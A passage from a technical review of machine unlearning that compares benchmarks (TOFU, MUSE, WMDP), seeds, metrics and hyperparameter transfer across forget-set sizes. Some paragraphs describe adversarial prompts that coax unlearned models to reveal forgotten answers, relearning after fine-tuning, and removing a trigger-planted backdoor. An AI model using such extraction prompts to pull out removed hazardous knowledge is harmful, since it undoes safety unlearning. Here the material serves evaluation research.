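| Refusal instruction (Turani and colleagues) | 40, then 200 | 0.003, then $6 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.40, then 0.39 |
| GUARD-IT (Turani and colleagues) | 40, then 200 | 0.77, then 0.0014 | 0.15, then 0.19 |
| *Nullify* | 200, then 400 | 0.96, then 0.58 | 0.050, then 0.055 |
| *Temper-Then-Tilt*, mean of five runs | 200, then 400 | 0.91, then 0.67 | 0.055, then 0.052 |

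The refusal instruction left almost the same gap on both sets, yet its p-value fell by a factor of about 50 billion. For Temper-Then-Tilt, the score got worse while the average gap got slightly smaller. GUARD-IT's gap grew, so it was probably less effective on the larger set. But even if the gap had stayed at 0.15, the p-value would have dropped to about 0.02 and the method would still have failed.

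Maini and colleagues give a rough idea of how large a gap is normal. They compared models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of TOFU, using only questions that neither model in a pair had seen. Their p-values imply gaps of 0.10 and 0.15 with 40 questions, and 0.06 with 200. By that standard, GUARD-IT's gap on the small set was no larger than the difference between two models that had never learned the answers, while its gap on the larger set was about three times as large. This comparison is loose because the models differed.

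Much of the literature ignores sample size when interpreting these scores. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares methods by whether they pass the threshold at 1%, 5% and 10%, and explains that larger sets generally make the task harder. That is probably true, but the same threshold also becomes harder to pass as the set grows. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) defends the 0.05 threshold by arguing that a dataset of 4,000 examples keeps the test from being too sensitive to small differences, but more data makes the test more sensitive. If all 4,000 examples went into the test, a gap of 0.03 would be enough to fail. If only the forget set did, the size of the whole dataset would be irrelevant.

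*CLEAR* (2024), an early benchmark that adds images to invented authors, compared the p-value with ordinary measures of distance between distributions. It found that the p-value sometimes misrepresented the difference and used the Jensen-Shannon distance instead.

A ruined model can also pass. Maini and colleagues warned that a model producing gibberish may give similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, which can make its truth ratios look like those of a retrained model. This happened in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, which tuned each method for the highest forget quality. On the 200-question set, the settings chosen for RMU passed with all five random seeds, scoring between 0.39 and 0.63, but model utility was zero every time.

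### Reference answers and random seeds

The score also depends on which wording of the correct answer goes into the truth ratio. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove TOFU's 40-question set from an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Forget quality, which they report on a logarithmic scale where zero is best, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but in their examples the model still reproduced the supposedly forgotten answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the truth ratio with the original ones, the score dropped to −31.05. They saw a drop on the 400-question set too, so the problem isn't confined to small samples.

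Scores also change when the test questions change. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generated new text related in meaning to the material a model had been trained to forget, then compared scores on the two. In 61.1% of the comparisons, the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. A developer who enlarges a test set with differently worded questions may therefore see a change in scores unrelated to how much the model had to forget.

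Then there is chance. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the data, which a number called a seed controls. Unlearning often has its own seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, point out that researchers usually repeat the unlearning several times but start from the same trained model. If they train $I$ models and run unlearning $J$ times on each, the variance of the average score is

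$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the training seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to the unlearning seed. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term. With a single trained model, the first remains in full, however large $J$ is.

Lanyon and colleagues measured how results on image classifiers varied across 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds. For a corrected version of SSD, which shrinks weights whose importance exceeds a cutoff, accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across training seeds. It did not vary across unlearning seeds because the method is deterministic, so the usual practice of varying only the unlearning seed would have shown no variation. They had not retuned the cutoff for the corrected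 version, which may have made it less stable. Some other methods varied very little.

A smaller test used five training seeds on TOFU's 40-question set. For some methods, including gradient ascent, both utility and forget quality varied across seeds over nearly the full range of possible scores. One run at each size therefore can't establish a trend.

Converting p-values to gaps makes this variation easier to interpret. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, SimNPO with one group of settings scored 0.967, 0.003, 0.641, 0.700 and 0.367 on the 400-question set across five seeds. The best and worst scores correspond to gaps of about 0.035 and 0.13. The variation is real, but the pass and fail labels make it look larger than it is, because a gap of 0.13 would also have passed with 200 questions.

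### What output scores leave out

Even a precise score may measure only whether the model shows the targeted material. Abdul Muizz and colleagues scored unlearning in image classifiers by adding two differences in accuracy from a retrained model, one on the retained classes and one on the forgotten class. They then tried a trivial edit, a mask that fixes the forgotten class's output so low that the classifier never chooses it and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

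| Method | Distance from retraining on CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-20 / CIFAR-100, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Output mask | 0.09 / 0.25 / 0.33 |
| SSD | 0.29 / 0.26 / 0.51 |
| UnAct | 0.08 / 0.80 / 1.14 |

The mask scored about as well as the real methods. It needs no forget images, so its score would be the same with five images as with 5,000. A steady score across sample sizes is therefore poor evidence that a method removes more when given more to remove.

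Abdul Muizz and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to recognise the forgotten class from the network's last internal features. After every unlearning method, the probe ranked a random image of that class above a random image of another class about 98% of the time or more. This doesn't prove that knowledge of the class had survived, because the same kind of probe reached about 96% or more on networks retrained without the class. In those networks, features learned from other classes were enough to identify it. Internal tests therefore need a retrained model for comparison, just as output tests do.

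GUARD-IT is a similar case in a language model. It passed TOFU's test on the 40-question set without changing any weights, so deleting its stored steering vectors restores the original model. This may be acceptable if users can reach the model only through a company's servers, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP can miss hazardous knowledge that a model still has. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that a model can choose the wrong option and still reveal hazardous information in its explanation.

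### Measures that work across sizes

The gap $D$ is a better basis for comparison than its p-value, although chance inflates it in small samples. Two independent samples from the same distribution would differ on average by about 0.18 with 40 questions, 0.08 with 200 and 0.06 with 400. The real figures are probably lower, because both models answer the same questions. Researchers can account for this inflation by measuring the gap between two retrained models at each size, or by drawing random samples of the same size from every forget set. Equal sample sizes also make p-values comparable. *The Erasure Illusion* took the second approach, comparing 100 items from each source and reporting the difference in standard deviations.

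Cho and colleagues propose another distance, called FADE. It samples 100 answers to each question from both the unlearned and the retrained model, and measures how much the two models differ in the probability they assign to each answer. Because FADE is an average, adding questions makes it more precise without pushing it towards a failing score. By this measure, many methods with good conventional scores had moved the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

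Rates can be compared across sample sizes if they come with intervals. Suppose a model still gives 2 of 40 forgotten answers, or 5%. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits rates near zero, runs from about 1% to 17%. At 20 of 400, the rate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%.

Model utility can be compared across forget-set sizes as long as the test questions stay the same. TOFU's questions on real authors and world facts stay the same, but the invented authors left outside the forget set differ between splits. Limiting the invented authors to the 180 who are in none of the three forget sets would fix this. The average probability of forgotten answers can also be compared across sizes if each unlearned model is measured against a model retrained for the same split, since the retrained models of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also scored lower on the larger sets.

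## Experiments in which more material must be removed

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested two Llama models on TOFU's three forget sets with five random seeds, keeping each older method's settings the same at every forget-set size. The table of utility scores includes three methods designed to protect the model better than plain NPO does. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that alters an update when forgetting and retaining conflict. PDU adjusts its retain weight during training. BLADE, the new method, also adjusts its retain weight, and it repairs damage before each forgetting step.

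| Method | One-billion-parameter model, 40 / 200 / 400 pairs | Three-billion-parameter model, 40 / 200 / 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the pairs | 0.597 / 0.599 / 0.591 | 0.663 / 0.659 / 0.661 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.596 / 0.008 / 0.000 | 0.668 / 0.481 / 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.596 / 0.454 / 0.393 | 0.668 / 0.542 / 0.549 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.598 / 0.518 / 0.089 | 0.667 / 0.640 / 0.385 |
| RMU | 0.557 / 0.546 / 0.572 | 0.657 / 0.644 / 0.647 |
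| PDU | 0.602 / 0.588 / 0.592 | 0.692 / 0.687 / 0.680 |
| BLADE | 0.599 / 0.597 / 0.593 | 0.654 / 0.655 / 0.647 |

With 40 pairs, hardly any method did noticeable harm, so a developer who tested only that size would have had little reason to prefer one to another. BLUR-NPO is the most misleading case, because it kept more utility than NPO with 200 pairs but lost most of it with 400. Its results at 400 pairs also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.14 around a mean of 0.089 on the smaller model and 0.17 around 0.385 on the larger. Utility can't be negative, so some runs must have kept far more of it than others, and a developer who ran the method only once could have seen either a fairly useful model or a ruined one.

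With NPO, utility stopped falling between 200 and 400 pairs on the larger model but kept falling on the smaller one. NPO's default learning rate in these runs was $3 \times 10^{-5}$, three times both the rate for gradient ascent and the rate Zhang and colleagues had used for NPO. Some of the utility loss may come from this learning rate rather than from NPO itself.

Damage from unlearning may be hard to recognise because a model can lose accuracy and still write fluently. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, grade answers from 0 to 2 for accuracy and writing quality. After NPO on the larger Llama, accuracy on material the model should have kept fell from 1.84 with 40 pairs to 1.55 with 200 and 1.52 with 400, while writing quality stayed above 1.99. Gradient ascent with 200 pairs left accuracy at 1.45 and writing quality at 1.98. With 400 pairs, both were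 zero, so fluent output with 200 pairs did not show that the same settings would be safe with 400.

RMU's default of 80 updates makes 64 passes over 40 pairs but only about six over 400. Even so, both models forgot the larger sets more thoroughly. On the larger model, the average probability of an answer it was meant to forget fell from 0.86 to 0.60 to 0.39 as the set grew. Fixing the number of updates may have limited the damage to utility, but the amount of forgetting still depended on the size of the set. With SimNPO, the larger model also forgot too little, and the answers it was meant to forget kept a probability of about 0.9 at every set size.

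### Too weak at 40 pairs, too strong at 400

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also tried to recover forgotten answers from the smaller Llama by adding adversarial instructions to forget-set questions. In one instruction, they told the model to answer instead of apologising, and in another, to begin by saying that it knew the answer. They counted an attack as successful if the response closely overlapped the original answer.

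| Method | Successful attacks at 40 / 200 / 400 pairs |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 26% / 5% / 0% |
| NPO | 23% / 13% / 2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 40% / 28% / 9% |
| RMU | 26% / 25% / 11% |
| SimNPO | 50% / 55% / 53% |
| PDU | 9% / 6% / 3% |
| BLADE | 3% / 2% / 3% |

Gradient ascent's result of zero means little because the model could no longer answer anything by then. NPO's row shows a real trade-off. Its settings left more than a fifth of the small set open to a simple attack. The same settings left almost none of the large set open, but the model lost a third of its utility.

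PDU's forgetting also grew stronger as the number of pairs increased, as with the other methods, but its utility stayed steady. With 40 pairs, it gave the forgotten answers a probability of 0.186, close to the 0.166 of a model retrained without them. With 400 pairs, the probability was 0.004, against 0.116 for retraining. PDU's combined score rose from 0.690 to 0.740 to 0.797, while retrained models scored only 0.66 to 0.68. This score is the harmonic mean of utility and two measures of forgetting, and it rises with any further drop in the probability of the forgotten answers, even below the retrained model's level.

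A test of privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could tell that the forgotten text had been in the training data. A score of zero means that the model resembles a retrained one, a negative score means that traces remain, and a positive score means that unlearning overshot. With the same settings throughout, PDU scored −39 with 40 pairs, 5 with 200 and 59 with 400. Those settings were right only for the middle set if the goal is a model that looks as if it had never seen the data. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues treat positive scores as harmless, but Lee and colleagues, who defined the measure for MUSE, count large ones as a failure. BLADE overshot at every size, with scores of 88, 51 and 57, and it sometimes answers forgotten questions with strings that aren't language. This may be acceptable for dangerous knowledge, but it makes the removal easy to spot.

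### Larger sets of news articles

MUSE tests much larger removals than TOFU. Its scalability test uses forget sets of 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens of BBC articles. Lee and colleagues tried gradient ascent, NPO and four variants with a retain term, using a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Utility fell as the forget set grew.

Plain gradient ascent and NPO can't show that trend, because both had already reduced utility to zero after a single epoch at the smallest size, 0.8 million tokens. The four variants could still lose utility, since at that size they scored between 27 and 45 for knowledge of the retained articles, compared with 55 for a retrained model. The scalability test measured only utility, so it can't show whether forgetting improved or got worse as the set grew.

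This experiment reused only some of the old settings, because MUSE's stopping rule set the number of epochs separately for each run. But the rule checks the model only once per epoch, and an epoch gets longer as the forget set grows. Each update covered 65,536 tokens, so an epoch took about 12 updates for a forget set of 0.8 million tokens and about 50 for one of 3.3 million. Unlearning could ruin a model before the first check. Some of the decline that Lee and colleagues measured may come from the timing of the checks, and checking after a fixed number of updates would avoid this.

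Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that PDU was the best of all the methods they tried on the standard-size News set. On the enlarged set, PDU's combined MUSE score fell from 0.577 to 0.005, while BLADE's stayed above 0.52. The score is a harmonic mean of three parts, so at least one part must have fallen almost to zero, most likely the one that measures the knowledge the model should have kept.

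The number of updates is a plausible explanation for why PDU still worked after a tenfold increase on TOFU but failed after a fourfold increase on News. Ten epochs over TOFU's largest forget set take about 125 updates. By the arithmetic above, ten epochs take about 120 updates on the standard News set and about 500 on the enlarged one. TOFU's largest set therefore requires roughly as many updates as the smallest set in the News test. A method that passes at all three TOFU sizes has not been tested with nearly as many updates as the larger News sets require, so the ratio between two sizes is a poor guide to how demanding a test was.

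The same arithmetic complicates the comparison with BLADE. PDU trained for ten epochs, so a larger set meant proportionally more training. BLADE caps its number of updates, at 300 for News, and that cap may contribute as much to its stability as the rest of its design does. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attribute the stability to the design, noting that PDU's loss on the retained data fluctuated during training while BLADE's settled. Both explanations could be true. The test covered only these two methods, so it provides no evidence about NPO or RMU at that size.

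### Larger removals without collapse

Other experiments have removed more material without destroying the model, though they tested less than their sizes suggest. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) edits a model's weights directly, so that a question about a forgotten fact leads to an end-of-text signal instead of the answer. On a three-billion-parameter Llama, increasing the number of facts from 10 to 1,000 raised the running time roughly in proportion, from about 0.04 hours to between 3.35 and 3.82 hours, while memory use hardly changed. These runs did not measure forgetting or utility.

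For those, Lin and colleagues ran separate tests with 50 and 1,000 facts, and used a different version of the method in each. The mathematics explains why. The version for small sets multiplies the weights of a layer by a matrix that removes every direction in which the layer used to respond to the forgotten facts. If the layer's output has $d$ dimensions and there are $n$ facts, the number of directions left is

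$$d - r \;\ge\; d - n$$

where $r$ is the number of independent directions among the $n$ responses. In this Llama, $d$ is 3,072. Fifty facts can block at most 1.6% of the directions, but 1,000 facts can block a third of them, and the layer loses these directions for all inputs, including those unrelated to the facts. No choice of learning rate or loss weight would change that.

The version for large sets adds a correction to the weights instead. It allows only corrections that leave the layer's response to a large sample of general text unchanged, and finds the best one by gradient descent. The size of the target set determined which algorithm was suitable, as well as which settings. The results for 1,000 facts come from two collections of factual questions, MCF and ZsRE. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. AlphaEdit is an earlier editing method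 with a similar restriction.

| Method, with 1,000 facts | Probability of forgotten answers (MCF / ZsRE) | Accuracy on related facts (MCF / ZsRE) | Perplexity (MCF / ZsRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.1% / 33.8% | 20.6% / 29.6% | 12.9 / 12.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.1% | over 1,000 / over 1,000 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% / 27.7% | 15.7% / 28.0% | 12.8 / 13.3 |
| ZeroUnlearn, version for large sets | 0% / 25.3% | 12.4% / 25.3% | 13.1 / 13.6 |

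With 1,000 facts to remove, ZeroUnlearn removed too much on MCF and too little on ZsRE. On MCF, the model lost 40% of its accuracy on related facts, while on ZsRE it kept three quarters of the original probability of the answers it was meant to forget. Perplexity barely changed, so it would not have revealed either problem on its own.

*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* removed invented people from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It removed one to four of the 20 people in its dataset, or 5% to 20%, so the percentages are similar to TOFU's but the number of people is smaller. Before unlearning, the seven-billion-parameter model reproduced 91.5% of the personal details correctly. After four people were removed, it got between 50% and 75% right for the people it should have remembered, depending on the method, when the question named the person. Its score on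 a general test of image understanding fell less, from 71.3 to between 68.7 and 70.7. Unlearning mostly harmed the model's knowledge of the other invented people, who have the most in common with the targets.

The amount of training probably explains why nothing collapsed. With about 128 examples per person, batches of 64 and five epochs, forgetting one person takes about 10 updates and forgetting four takes about 40. Gradient ascent on TOFU had ruined the smaller Llama by about the 62nd update. The vision-language experiment also had a higher learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights, so the update counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, many text models also don't collapse after the amount of training this experiment used.

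The results also differed between models. With identical settings, NPO left 22% of the targeted details in the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% in the 13-billion-parameter model, which also retained more of the information it was supposed to keep. Gradient ascent on the 200-pair TOFU set similarly ruined the smaller Llama but only damaged the larger one. A developer who changes the model and the size of the target set at the same time therefore can't tell which change made the old settings fail.

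### More text or more overlap?

Some of the damage on TOFU's larger sets may come from entanglement rather than quantity. In addition to measuring shared vocabulary, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared word frequencies in the forget and retain sets, giving more weight to distinctive words. On their scale, where 1 means identical proportions, the similarity was 0.172 for the 40-pair set, 0.347 for 200 pairs and 0.449 for 400. The overlap in names of people, places and organisations also rose, from 0.6% to 4.7%.

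Part of the increase comes from the larger sets being longer. GPT-4 wrote all of TOFU's authors to the same pattern, so the more of them a forget set includes, the more closely its word frequencies match those of any other large sample of the same material. The average author in the 400-pair set is not necessarily harder to separate from the retained authors than the average author in the 40-pair set. But a larger set makes it more likely that each retained author closely resembles a forgotten one, and this could actually cause damage.

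MUSE partly tests whether growing similarity of wording explains the loss of utility. Its forgotten and retained News articles all come from the BBC, and their similarity is already 0.957 at the standard size, so it could barely rise when Lee and colleagues added more articles of the same kind. Utility still fell and PDU collapsed, which the extra training can explain but growing similarity can't.

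Similarity in wording also predicts damage poorly when the amount of text is roughly constant. The Harry Potter novels and the fan encyclopaedia in MUSE's Books part have a similarity of only 0.391, yet GradDiff with the same settings did far more harm there than on News, leaving a retained-knowledge score of 0.004 compared with 0.269. NPO and RMU did slightly less harm on Books than on News. They kept 84% and 87% of the retrained model's score on Books, and both kept 79% on News.

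None of this rules out entanglement as a cause. Two texts with few words in common can still depend on the same internal features of a model, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured only the texts. They suspect that entanglement explains the generally low scores on News, but they call this an assumption. A cleaner TOFU experiment would use the same retain set for every removal size, such as the 3,600 pairs left after the largest removal, and would compare runs with equal numbers of updates as well as runs with equal numbers of epochs. It could also include several forget sets of the same size with different amounts of overlap. If damage increased with overlap among these sets, entanglement would be the better explanation.

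### Whether new settings would have helped

When default settings fail on a larger forget set, a developer learns not to reuse them there, but not whether better settings exist. The method may fail at that size with any settings, in which case tuning would be wasted effort. Only an experiment that chooses settings again at the new size can distinguish these cases, and most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that kept the old ones. PDU and BLUR-NPO were tuned separately for each benchmark, but not for each size of forget set.

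Zhang and colleagues reported the clearest case of successful retuning in 2024, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They extended TOFU beyond its usual limit, to forget sets of 20%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the data, or 800 to 3,600 question-answer pairs. With a retain weight of 1, NPO passed the usual threshold for forget quality at 20% and 30%, where every other method failed, but it failed at 50%, with a p-value of about 0.001. When they raised the retain weight to 5, it passed at 50% with a utility above 0.55. At 90%, a weight of 12 gave the same result.

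Changes in sample size don't explain the failure at 50%. For every forget set above 10%, Zhang and colleagues scored forgetting on at most 300 questions from the standard 400-pair set. With 300 questions, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 0.16 between the unlearned and retrained models, and passing requires a gap of 0.11 or less. So the model with the old weight was measurably further from a retrained one than passing allows, though not extremely far.

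A stronger retain term improved forgetting, which may be surprising. Forget quality is higher when the unlearned model behaves more like a retrained model, and a retrained model answers questions about unknown authors in good English with plausible but wrong details. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain term preserves the grammar and usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. A larger forget set puts more pressure on that shared form, so protecting it would plausibly take a stronger retain term.

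The range of good weights also seems to have shifted. On the 400-pair set (10%), raising the weight from 2 to 5 made forget quality worse, but on the 2,000-pair set (50%), a weight of 5 was enough to pass. A developer who had tuned carefully at 10% would have rejected the value that later worked at 50%. A weight of 2 might also have worked at 50%, so these results are evidence that the range shifted, but they don't measure how far.

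The result at 90% needs more caution. Only 400 pairs remain to be retained, and TOFU uses these same pairs to test retained knowledge, so the model trained repeatedly on part of its own test. Utility also includes questions about real authors and world facts, so the model can't have collapsed, but the overlap may have inflated its score. Forgetting was tested on at most a ninth of the pairs to be forgotten.

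Even with the best stopping time for each set size, gradient ascent never passed the forget-quality threshold on the 200-pair or the 400-pair set, with or without a retain term of weight 1. Zhang and colleagues chose those stopping times by reporting each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. A developer could not find that epoch without a retrained model for comparison.

This is decent evidence that a better stopping time would not have made gradient ascent succeed, but it has two gaps. On the larger sets, they tested the model only once per epoch, every 6 or 12 updates, and could have missed a brief peak like the one at the sixth update on the 40-pair set. They also did not try other learning rates for gradient ascent on TOFU, and a lower one would have made the peak last longer.

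BLADE is a less obvious case of retuning. Its results on TOFU are steady across forget-set sizes, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues capped training at 250 updates for the two smaller sets and at 500 for the largest. The higher cap may have been essential or may have made no difference, since BLADE normally stops by itself once forgetting levels off. BLADE also adjusts its own learning rate. A tenth of the way to the cap, it compares the speed of forgetting with a target and multiplies the learning rate by a factor between 0.3 and 3. Its stability therefore supports using settings that adapt to the forget set rather than carrying a fixed operating point from a small set to a large one.

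Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran the most thorough search of settings in these experiments, but with a small amount of targeted data. They tried eight values for each of five BLADE settings on three datasets, for a total of 120 runs. For TOFU they used the 40-pair set, where changing any one setting varied the combined score by at most 0.045, so almost any reasonable value works at that size. Repeating the 40 TOFU runs with 400 pairs would show whether the range of good values stays as wide, narrows or moves.

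## Experiments in which the target stays the same but the examples change

A developer rarely has every example of what a model should forget. A company might have only five samples of an image category it must remove, and a laboratory might collect thirty documents on a hazard that thousands of documents describe. In such cases the target is fixed, but the number of examples can vary.

Abdul Muizz and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. Using a ResNet-18 image classifier and the same three versions of the CIFAR images as before, they removed five classes from each version, one at a time. They gave each method between one image of the class and all of them (5,000 on CIFAR-10, 2,500 on CIFAR-20 and 500 on CIFAR-100). The method always had to remove the whole class. They chose each method's settings once, using all the images, after trying 90 or 100 combinations, and reused those settings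 for every smaller number of images.

Besides SSD and UnAct, the experiments also covered LFSSD, a version of SSD that needs no labels because it measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output. Both SSD and LFSSD used importance scores computed from the entire training set, so they always had more information than UnAct. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over the five classes. The score is again the distance from a retrained model in percentage points, so lower is better.

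| Images supplied | SSD | LFSSD | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.85 | 84.34 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 89.85 | 67.07 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 77.02 | 39.40 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 85.35 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 33.76 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 51.39 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 25.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 (whole class) | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

None of the three methods would have given a developer reason to worry when used with the whole class, but SSD's score with five images was close to the unedited model's 93.72.

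A score near 90 can come from either under-forgetting or collapse, and SSD produced both. With few images, it cut accuracy on the retained classes by as much as 85 points when forgetting some classes, and left other forgotten classes largely recognisable. With one image, LFSSD ruined the network for all five forgotten classes, and accuracy on the retained classes averaged 11%, about chance level. Across 125 runs on the three datasets, UnAct's retained-class accuracy was never more than 2.45 points below a retrained model's.

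SSD's scores also fluctuate, from 34 with 100 images to 51 with 500. Each score averages five classes, so one class going from success to complete failure adds about 18 points. The overall trend is clear, but differences between neighbouring rows may come from one or two classes.

UnAct did not always outperform LFSSD. On CIFAR-100, LFSSD came closer to the retrained model from five images upwards, scoring 0.44 compared with UnAct's 1.37. UnAct also needed more than one image on this dataset. With a single image, it scored 12.19, mostly because the model still recognised some of the forgotten class.

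### Retuning SSD at each size

SSD may have failed because its cutoff suited only the whole class, or because it can't work from a few images at any cutoff. To find out which, Abdul Muizz and colleagues chose a new cutoff for each number of images, taking the value between 5 and 50 that gave results closest to retraining.

| Images supplied | CIFAR-10, old / new cutoff | CIFAR-20, old / new cutoff | CIFAR-100, old / new cutoff |
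|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.85 / 87.47 | 72.95 / 64.62 | 46.14 / 46.14 |
| 10 | 77.02 / 77.02 | 57.46 / 55.91 | 45.57 / 25.17 |
| 100 | 33.76 / 31.20 | 39.23 / 22.48 | 17.10 / 5.31 |
| 500 | 51.39 / 8.91 | 18.02 / 1.83 | 0.51 / 0.51 (whole class) |
| 1,000 | 25.12 / 23.03 | 13.61 / 0.72 | – |

Both explanations are right, but for different numbers of images. The old cutoff caused most of the failure with 500 images on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-20. With ten images or fewer, the score stayed above 25 on every dataset, even with the best cutoff in the range.

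The improvement at 500 images on CIFAR-10 required only lowering the cutoff from 8 to 6. The results for the full class of 5,000 images help explain why such a small change mattered. There, a cutoff of 6 scored 8.53, 8 scored 0.29 and 10 scored 93.49, so the best cutoff was next to one that did far worse. A developer who had chosen the slightly worse cutoff of 6 would have done about as well with 500 images as with 5,000, although the same cutoff scored 23 with 1,000.

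SSD fails with very few images because of the importance ratio it computes from them. The images themselves hold enough information, since five were enough for UnAct. The ratio can reach at most 10 for a whole CIFAR-10 class but 10,000 for five images, so a noisy estimate can put many weights over the cutoff. Raising the cutoff prevents this, but where the old cutoff had not caused a collapse, the model then recognises more of the class than it did before.

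The search for better settings was incomplete. Abdul Muizz and colleagues applied each new cutoff to all five classes and left SSD's other settings unchanged, including the one that controls how much it shrinks a selected weight. On CIFAR-100, the best cutoff for one or five images was 50, the highest value allowed, so a higher one might have worked better. They did not retune LFSSD. A developer could not copy the procedure, because it requires a retrained model at every step.

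The evidence is also limited because the images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, each model came from a single training seed, and Abdul Muizz and colleagues selected the settings on the same test images they used for the final scores. Selecting settings this way probably makes all three methods look better than they are with the whole class, but it can't easily explain a rise from 0.29 to 89.85. A smaller test on a vision transformer, a different type of network, showed a similar pattern. SSD scored 34 with the whole class but at least 88 with 500 images or fewer, while UnAct scored 11.5 with the whole class and 12.6 with five images.

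### Thirty documents instead of 600

A small sample of the relevant text can also be enough to make a language model forget a subject. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU and NPO to random subsets of the WMDP forget sets. A *coreset* is a small subset that works about as well as the full data. The usual "full" set for WMDP is itself only the first 600 documents from a collection of about 25,000, so 5% of it is 30 documents.

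The table gives the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on WMDP's multiple-choice questions after unlearning. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The results for subsets are averages over five random draws.

| Documents used | RMU, biosecurity | NPO, biosecurity | RMU, cybersecurity | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 64.7% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
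| 600 | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% |
| 60 | 27.6% | 25.5% | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| 30 | 28.0% | 27.5% | 26.7% | 32.8% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by less than two points between the subsets and the full set. RMU worked with only six documents, while NPO needed about 30.

These results depended on training for many more epochs on the smaller subsets. RMU made one pass over 600 documents, 10 over 60, 20 over 30 and 100 over six, so the model always processed 600 documents in total, counting repeats. NPO's epochs rose in the same proportion, keeping its number of updates at about 140. The learning rate and other settings stayed the same. When Pal and colleagues kept RMU's default of one epoch, the subsets did not match the full set. With six documents, RMU needed more than 70 epochs to match it.

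The result therefore depends on which setting a developer holds fixed. If a developer tuned RMU on 600 documents and then applied it to 30, the model would forget too little with the same number of epochs, but would forget nearly the same amount as before with the same number of updates. Keeping the number of updates worked because both sets covered the same subject. 600 documents on new subjects might need more updates than 30 on one.

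Small subsets worked less well for removing particular texts. On MUSE News, a negative privacy-leakage score means traces of the articles remain. RMU scored 1.8 with the full set, −39 with 10% of it and −16 with 5%, even though training again lasted proportionally longer on the subsets. The 5% result varied widely (standard deviation 19). NPO with 10% of the articles scored −99.6, no better than the original model's −98.7. But NPO made only five passes over that 10%, compared with ten over the full set, so its poor score could be due to too little data or too little training.

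On MUSE Books, by contrast, RMU with a random 5% of the forget set suppressed verbatim recall about as well as RMU with the full set. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to retain (a score of 55 instead of 40).

Pal and colleagues attribute the success of small subsets to a few influential words. They had another language model pick out the words related to biology, chemistry and disease, then ran RMU on those words alone for 300 epochs. This produced most of the drop in WMDP accuracy. A random 5% of the documents contained about 14% of the full set's keywords. Whether unlearning used the full set, a 5% subset or only the keywords, the model produced gibberish when asked to continue a passage about bacteria in urine cultures. RMU seems to have disrupted the model's handling of biomedical text in general instead of removing the contents of particular documents.

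Choosing the documents carefully made little difference on WMDP. Pal and colleagues tried three ways of scoring them, including how well the model had memorised each one, and most of the gains were within the variation among random draws. Later work found more benefit from selection, but mostly for retained abilities. *GRACE* (2026) selects both forget and retain examples by comparing their effects on the weights, and it usually preserved more utility than earlier selection methods for about the same amount of forgetting.

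Unlearning on the smaller sets may also be less durable. Adversarial prompts recovered about as much hazardous knowledge from models unlearned on subsets as from those unlearned on the full set. But when Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO models on 600 unrelated examples, some of the models unlearned on subsets regained that knowledge faster and more fully than those unlearned on the full set. The difference was clearest in a biosecurity model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. A developer who compared only the WMDP scores would have missed this difference.

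### When more examples do help

*RapidUn* studied the removal of an unwanted behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. Before unlearning, a Llama model with eight billion parameters was trained to give science-fiction answers whenever an instruction contained certain trigger phrases. Three methods were then each tested with 10, 20, 40 or 80 examples of this behaviour, always alongside 120 harmless examples. The table shows how often the triggers still worked, averaged over three seeds, first for phrases from the training data and then for new variants. Gradient ascent here included training on the harmless examples. LoReUn weights each example to be unlearned by its loss, while RapidUn bases the weights on estimates of how the examples affect one another.

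| Forget examples | Gradient ascent | LoReUn | RapidUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% / 20% | 31% / 19% | 24% / 15% |
| 20 | 31% / 18% | 26% / 16% | 19% / 12% |
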